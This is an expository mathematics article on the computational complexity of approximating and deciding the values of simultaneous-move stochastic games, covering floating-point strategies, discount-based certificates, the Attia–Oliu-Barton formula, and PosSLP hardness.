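Rounding does not recover the exact values here, because they can be irrational. The method also does not extend directly to the mean payoff with simultaneous moves. Its running time depends on the number of digits of λ, which doubles with every terrace in Purgatory.

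## The value of simultaneous-move games, 2013 to 2026

A near-optimal strategy for the game Purgatory can need probabilities with exponentially many digits, although each has a short formula. In 2013 Søren Frederiksen and Peter Bro Miltersen found a short way to write near-optimal strategies for every reachability game, but checking such a strategy still took more than polynomial time. In November 2026 Asadi and Chatterjee found proofs of approximate values that a computer can check in polynomial time, for both reachability and mean-payoff games.

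### Strategies in floating-point form

A floating-point number has the form x·2⁻ⁱ, where x is a whole number with a fixed number of binary digits and i is also written in binary. Writing out the probability 2 to the power −1,000,000 in full takes a million binary places, but its exponent takes only 20 binary digits. Rounding to u significant binary digits changes a number by a factor of at most about 1 + 2¹⁻ᵘ, however small the number is.

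Relative errors of this kind have little effect. If play moves to "won" and to "lost" with probability one in a million each per stage, raising the first probability by 1 percent changes the chance of winning only from 1/2 to 0.5025. In 2003 Solan proved a general bound for Markov chains with N states that are certain to reach an absorbing state. If every transition probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + η, the chance of ending in a given absorbing state changes by at most 4Nη. With 20 states, 14 significant digits in each probability keep this error below 1 percent.

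Frederiksen and Miltersen used this idea to show that ε-optimal strategies of polynomial length exist in reachability games. Checking a proposed strategy is harder. Once player 1's strategy is fixed, player 2 faces a Markov decision process. Linear programming solves it in time polynomial in the number of digits in the probabilities, but the probabilities have exponentially many digits when written as ordinary fractions. A computer can approximate the result of a single reply in floating-point arithmetic, but player 2 may have 2ⁿ pure stationary replies. The 2013 method therefore uses an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step, to determine whether some reply holds player 1 below the promised payoff. This places the problem in TFNP[NP], the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time with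 such an oracle.

This approach needs near-optimal stationary strategies, which do not always exist for the mean payoff. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke (2024), in *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*, avoided the problem by changing the game. At every stage, play moves with probability λ to an absorbing state that gives the current reward forever, and otherwise continues as before. The mean payoff of the new game equals the discounted payoff of the old one, so both players have optimal stationary strategies in the new game. For a small enough λ, its value is within ε of the original mean-payoff value. Its transition probabilities of about λ can be written in floating-point form, so the mean payoff has the same TFNP[NP] bound as reachability.

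Bose and colleagues evaluate a pair of strategies by removing states from the Markov chain one at a time. Each removal redirects transitions into the state to its successors and adds the expected reward and duration of passing through it. In a group of states that play never leaves, the mean payoff is the expected reward of a trip from a state back to itself, divided by the trip's expected duration.

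Their method also gives an exponential-time algorithm that decides, for a given game and ε, whether both players have ε-optimal stationary strategies. The output would be "yes" for Everett's penny game and "no" for the Big Match when ε is small. Their results extend to players who see only partial signals about the state and have a fixed number of memory states. Approximating the value of such games is NP-hard, even with one player and no memory. No such hardness result exists for games where players see the state and both actions.

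### The value as the zero of one matrix game

An algorithm that uses discounting in this way needs an explicit λ. The best general bound comes from the formula that Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) prove in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*.

Fix a pure stationary strategy i for player 1 and j for player 2 in a game with n states. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities and r the vector of rewards under this pair. Write D(i, j) for the determinant of I − (1 − λ)Q, and D_k(i, j) for the determinant of the same matrix with column k replaced by λr. By Cramer's rule, the discounted payoff from state k is D_k(i, j)/D(i, j). Now build a matrix W(z) with a row for every i, a column for every j, and the entries

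D_k(i, j) − z·D(i, j).

The discounted value of state k is the only number z for which val[W(z)] = 0.

The proof uses the linearity of a determinant in each row. A player's action in state s affects only row s, so randomising independently in every state averages the determinants over the pure stationary strategies. Let v be the discounted value. Player 1's optimal stationary strategy gives D_k − v·D ≥ 0 against every pure stationary strategy j of player 2, so as a mixture over the rows of W(v) it guarantees at least 0. The same argument for player 2 shows that val[W(v)] = 0. Every D(i, j) is at least λⁿ, so raising z by δ lowers val[W(z)] by at least δλⁿ, and no other z gives 0. The argument would not work for a matrix of the payoffs themselves, because each payoff is a ratio of determinants, and a ratio of two averages generally differs from the average of the ratios.

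In the Big Match, the two absorbing states contribute a factor of λ² to every entry. Without this factor, W(z) is:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1 − z | −z |
| Player 1 continues | −λz | λ(1 − z) |

Its value is λ(1 − 2z)/(1 + λ), which is 0 at z = 1/2 for every λ.

The mean-payoff value is the point where F(z), the limit of val[W(z)]/λⁿ as λ goes to 0, changes from positive to negative. In the Big Match, F(z) = 1 − 2z, so the value is 1/2. The undiscounted Shapley operator leaves every guess between 0 and 1 unchanged, so it cannot identify this value. Dividing by λⁿ before taking the limit keeps the information needed to find it.

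F need not be 0 at the value. For the absorbing game with discounted value √λ/(1 + √λ), F(z) is +∞ when z < 0 and −∞ when z > 0, so the value is 0, but F(0) = 1.

The formula gives an algorithm that repeatedly halves an interval, using the sign of F at the midpoint to choose which half to keep. If the game has n states and each player has two actions in every state, the matrix has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, or about a million entries for ten states. The algorithm treats each starting state separately, whereas Shapley's equation relates the values of all states.

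The entries of W(z) are polynomials in λ, so bounds on their coefficients show when the sign of val[W(z)] stops changing as λ falls. Oliu-Barton (2018), in *New algorithms for solving stochastic games*, turned this into an explicit rate. Suppose all rewards and probabilities are multiples of 1/N between 0 and 1. Let d be the smaller of the two players' numbers of pure stationary strategies, and let bit(p) be the number of binary digits of p. Then the discounted value is within 2⁻ʳ of the mean-payoff value for every λ up to

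2 to the power −[ 4nd(bit(n) + bit(d) + bit(N)) + rnd ].

For 40 states with two actions each, N = 2 and an error of 1/1,024, the exponent is about −9 × 10¹⁵. Writing this λ as a binary fraction would take about 9 × 10¹⁵ places, but its exponent has only 54 binary digits. Oliu-Barton notes that the bound is fairly tight. With p actions in each state, a λ with about p^(n/2) digits is still too large in some games.

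### A proof that needs no oracle

Asadi and Chatterjee start from a rate λ = 2^(−2ᴮ), where B has polynomial size by Oliu-Barton's bound. In the example with 40 states, B = 54 is enough. Their certificate, which proves that a number is close to the value, contains a stationary strategy σ for player 1 with a number L(s) for every state s, and a stationary strategy τ for player 2 with a number U(s) for every state s.

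The numbers L(s) must satisfy

L(s) ≤ Σ_a σ_a(s) [ λ r(s, a, b) + (1 − λ) Σ_t p(t | s, a, b) L(t) ]

for every state s and every action b of player 2. The numbers U(s) must satisfy the reverse inequality under τ for every action a of player 1. As in Shapley's proof, chaining these inequalities over the stages shows that σ guarantees at least L(s) and that τ holds player 1 to at most U(s). If U(s) − L(s) is at most ε, either number approximates the value. The published certificate also lists an upper bound for σ and a lower bound for τ, and it uses the overlap of the two intervals to show that L and U are close.

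The NP oracle was needed to search through player 2's replies. The numbers L(s) make this search unnecessary because one inequality per state and action covers every reply.

Everett's penny game gives a small example. Suppose winning pays 1 from the next stage on, and take λ = 2^(−2²⁰). Let player 1 guess "heads" with probability p = 2^(−2¹⁹), which is √λ, and claim L = 1 − 1/1,024. The two inequalities are

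- L ≤ (1 − λ)(1 − p) if the penny lies tails up,
- L ≤ (1 − λ)(p + (1 − p)L) if it lies heads up.

Both hold, but the second has a margin of only about p/1,024, or 2 to the power −524,298, so the two sides would come out equal in ordinary rounded arithmetic. For player 2, U = 1 works with any strategy. The discounted value therefore lies between 1,023/1,024 and 1.

### Exact arithmetic with tiny numbers

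The checker must do this arithmetic exactly, which floating-point form does not allow. Both 1/2 and 2^(−2ⁿ) are short floating-point numbers, but their difference has 2ⁿ − 1 significant digits. Asadi and Chatterjee instead use what they call the power-series representation, which writes a number as a sum of signed powers of two with the exponents in binary. In this form, the difference and 1 − λ each take two terms.

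To add two such numbers, a computer joins their lists of terms. To multiply them, it multiplies every term of one by every term of the other. To find the sign of a sum, it cancels opposite terms and merges equal ones until all exponents differ. For example, 2⁻³ + 2⁻³ becomes 2⁻². The sum then has the same sign as the term with the largest remaining power, because the smaller powers add up to less. A long chain of multiplications would make the lists enormous, but checking each inequality in the certificate requires multiplying at most three such numbers. The computer removes fractions in the game's description, such as 1/3, by multiplying the inequality by their denominators.

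The harder step is to prove that every game has a short certificate. The certificate's strategies come from optimal stationary strategies of the discounted game. If each player has at most m actions per state, deleting every probability below λε/(2m) reduces the payoff by at most ε, since the loss per stage is at most about λε and play lasts about 1/λ stages. Solan's theorem implies that rounding the remaining probabilities to a few significant digits changes the payoff only slightly.

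The bounds L(s) need more care, because the values of two states may differ only by about λ. Suppose state 2 pays 0 and leads to state 3, which pays 1/3 forever. Their values are (1 − λ)/3 and 1/3. No finite sum of powers of two equals 1/3, so L must lie below the values, and it must also satisfy L(2) ≤ (1 − λ)L(3). If λ is very small, rounding both values to 50 digits gives the same number, which violates the inequality.

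The solution is to round the gaps between values. Set

L(2) = c₁(1 − λ)/3 and L(3) = L(2) + c₂λ/3,

with factors c₁ and c₂ slightly below 1 that make each term a short sum of powers of two. Then (1 − λ)L(3) − L(2) = λ(1 − λ)(c₂ − c₁)/3, so the inequality holds exactly when c₂ ≥ c₁. In general, Asadi and Chatterjee sort all the values, multiply each gap by a factor that grows slightly from the lowest gap to the highest, and then truncate. Without growing factors, truncation can shrink a higher gap more than a lower one and break an inequality.

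The rounded bounds have the form L = f(v), where v(s) is the value of state s once σ is fixed. The function f is increasing and convex, and f(x) ≤ x. For any action of player 2, let r be the expected reward and p(t) the probability of moving to state t. Then

f(v(s)) ≤ f( λr + (1 − λ) Σ p(t)v(t) ) ≤ λf(r) + (1 − λ) Σ p(t)f(v(t)) ≤ λr + (1 − λ) Σ p(t)f(v(t)).

The first step holds because player 2 minimises, so v(s) is at most what any action gives. The second follows from convexity, and the third uses f(r) ≤ r. This is the inequality the checker tests. There are at most n + 1 gaps, so each L(s) is a sum of at most n + 1 short numbers.

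Every game therefore has a short certificate, and approximating the value is in TFNP, even when ε is written in binary. The gap problem is in NP ∩ coNP, because a certificate with L(s) ≥ α proves one answer and one with U(s) ≤ α proves the other. For reachability games, this confirms the 2004 claim, whose original proof was wrong.

The certificate proves a value but does not provide a good mean-payoff strategy for player 1. In the Big Match, for example, σ stops with a tiny constant probability, which guarantees a mean payoff of only 0.

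The same certificates work for parity games with simultaneous moves, with a separate discount rate for each priority instead of the single λ. *Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (2024) had lowered the bound for these games from PSPACE to TFNP[NP], and the new certificates lower it to TFNP. The certificates also replace the oracle in the method of Bose and colleagues when the opponent sees both the state and the player's memory. Fixing the player's strategy then leaves a Markov decision process whose states are pairs of a game state and a memory state.

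### Comparing the value with an exact threshold

Deciding whether the value is at least α remains harder. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that this problem is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether the last result of a straight-line program is positive. A straight-line program is a list of steps, each of which writes down 0 or 1 or adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. A program that starts with 1, doubles it and then squares the result 20 times has 22 steps but produces an integer with more than a million binary digits, so computing the last result in full can take exponential time. Allender and colleagues showed that SQRT-SUM reduces to PosSLP, so the new lower bound is at least as strong as the old one.

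The reduction turns a program into a reachability game that always ends in a win or a loss for player 1. Give each state the score x = (chance of winning) − (chance of losing) under optimal play, which lies between −1 and 1. Exchanging the players' roles changes the sign of a score, and a fair coin toss between two states averages their scores. To multiply the scores x and y of two states, the construction adds a state in which both players choose between two actions:

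| | Player 2 plays first action | Player 2 plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays first action | 1/2 + (x − y)/4 | −1/2 + (x + y)/4 |
| Player 1 plays second action | −1/2 − (x + y)/4 | 1/2 − (x − y)/4 |

Player 1 does best to play their first action with probability 1/2 + y/4, which gives exactly xy/8 against both of player 2's actions. Player 2 can hold player 1 to the same score by playing their own first action with probability 1/2 − x/4.

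Scores cannot exceed 1, so the construction represents each integer as the ratio of the scores of two states. For the integer 1, both states have score 1. For 1 + 1, the numerator state has score 1/8 and the denominator state has score 1/16, so the ratio is 2. Multiplying 2 by itself gives states with scores 1/512 and 1/2,048, so the ratio is 4. Each step of the program adds only a constant number of states.

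At the end, the construction replaces the result z with 2z − 1, which is odd and so never 0. The numerator state for 2z − 1 has a value of at least 1/2 exactly when z is positive.

These games have no cycles, so play ends after at most as many stages as there are states. The result holds even if each player has two actions and no transition involves chance. The only difficulty is that the value can be doubly exponentially close to 1/2. Approximating the value is easy, because a computer can work backwards from the end and round at each state, and the rounding errors at most add up along a play.

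For the upper bound, Asadi and Chatterjee use the fact that the mean-payoff value solves a polynomial equation of bounded degree with bounded coefficients. So if the value differs from a rational threshold α, it differs by at least η = 2^(−2ᴷ), where K has polynomial size. They choose λ so small that the discounted value is within η/4 of the mean-payoff value, and set c = α − η/2. The discounted value is then above c if the mean-payoff value is at least α, and below c otherwise.

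Each of these strict comparisons can be proved with real numbers that give a strategy and bounds like those in the certificate. The formula "there are numbers σ and L that satisfy the inequalities, with L(s) > c" expresses a "yes" answer, and a similar formula with τ and U expresses a "no" answer. Repeated squaring defines the tiny constants in a few lines, with x₀ = 1/2, x₁ = x₀², x₂ = x₁², and so on. The threshold problem therefore reduces to the existential theory of the reals, which puts it in the class ∃ℝ. Negating the formula for "no" gives a formula for "yes" in which every variable is bound by "for every", so the problem also reduces to the universal theory and is in co-∃ℝ. The 2008 formula for the mean payoff switched three times between "for every" and "there is". For reachability games, only the reduction to the universal theory was previously known.

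Two 2026 preprints, one by Alex Meiburg and one by OpenAI, are relevant to this bound because they give arguments that ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy. OpenAI's manuscript, *Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy*, is dated 4 October and is part of the *OpenAI Math Collection*. The first level of the hierarchy contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of an exponentially large set of short candidates pass a quick test. Each later level may use the previous one as an oracle, and all levels lie in PSPACE. The new formula for the threshold problem contains no switches, so a theorem about ∃ℝ applies to it directly.

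Asadi and Chatterjee point out that if ∃ℝ lies in low levels of the counting hierarchy, the threshold problem does too. If the threshold problem were also PSPACE-complete, the hierarchy would collapse to one of its levels. Allender and colleagues had already placed PosSLP in the hierarchy, but putting the threshold problem there too would not show that it is as easy as PosSLP or give a practical algorithm for it.

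### How much the lower bounds are worth

The table gives the bounds for simultaneous-move games in December 2026.

| Problem | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the mean-payoff value with a threshold | ∃ℝ ∩ co-∃ℝ | PosSLP-hard |
| Approximate the mean-payoff value | TFNP | As hard as simple stochastic games |
| Approximate the discounted value, with λ written in binary | Polynomial time | None |
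| Approximate the mean-payoff value if every state recurs | Polynomial time | None |

Approximating the value of a simultaneous-move game is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games. This lower bound was evidence of difficulty while no polynomial-time algorithm for those games was known, and Asadi and Chatterjee still call finding one a major open problem. The polynomial fixed-point search of November 2026 puts simple stochastic games in P, so the bound is no longer evidence that approximation is hard. No known result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for approximating the value of every simultaneous-move game. The approximation problem is also in TFNP, so it is unlikely to be NP-hard, because NP-hardness would imply that NP equals coNP.

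The same search gives the last row of the table and improves the FNP bound of Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen for recurring-state games. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expected time from any state to any other is at most H under all strategies. For every pair of stationary strategies, the discounted payoff differs from the mean payoff by at most λH, so the values also differ by at most λH. Taking λ = ε/(2H) makes this difference at most ε/2. Since H has polynomially many digits, so does λ, and the search approximates the discounted value to within ε/2 in polynomial time. This gives the mean-payoff value to within ε.

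For general games, λ may need exponentially many digits. The running time of the search grows with the number of digits of λε, and there are more than 2ᴮ of them when λ = 2^(−2ᴮ). A short description of λ does not help, because the search also has to write out its queries and their answers.

Searching for an approximate fixed point of the undiscounted operator does not avoid this. In Purgatory with n terraces, take the guess v₁ = 0.9 for the first terrace, which is wrong by 0.1. Then work back from Paradise, with vₙ₊₁ = 1, and set

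vᵢ = vᵢ₊₁² / (2vᵢ₊₁ − v₁)

for i = n, n − 1, …, 2. The operator leaves all these values unchanged and moves only v₁. If vᵢ₊₁ exceeds v₁ by e, then the right-hand side exceeds v₁ by e²/(v₁ + 2e), so the excess is roughly squared at each terrace. It starts at 0.1 in Paradise, and the operator ends up moving v₁ by less than 10 to the power −2ⁿ. With 20 terraces, a search would need more than a million decimal digits to tell this wrong guess from a fixed point.

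The example shows a weakness of the search, but not that the problem is hard. The polynomial-time algorithm of Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen for states of value 1 identifies every terrace of Purgatory at once, because it depends only on which transitions are possible. Lu and colleagues avoid long numbers in another way, for turn-based games with a fixed number of chance states. They bound the number of arithmetic operations regardless of how many digits the numbers have. Their bound relies on comparing finitely many pure stationary strategies, so it does not carry over directly to games with simultaneous moves, where players may have to randomise with irrational probabilities.
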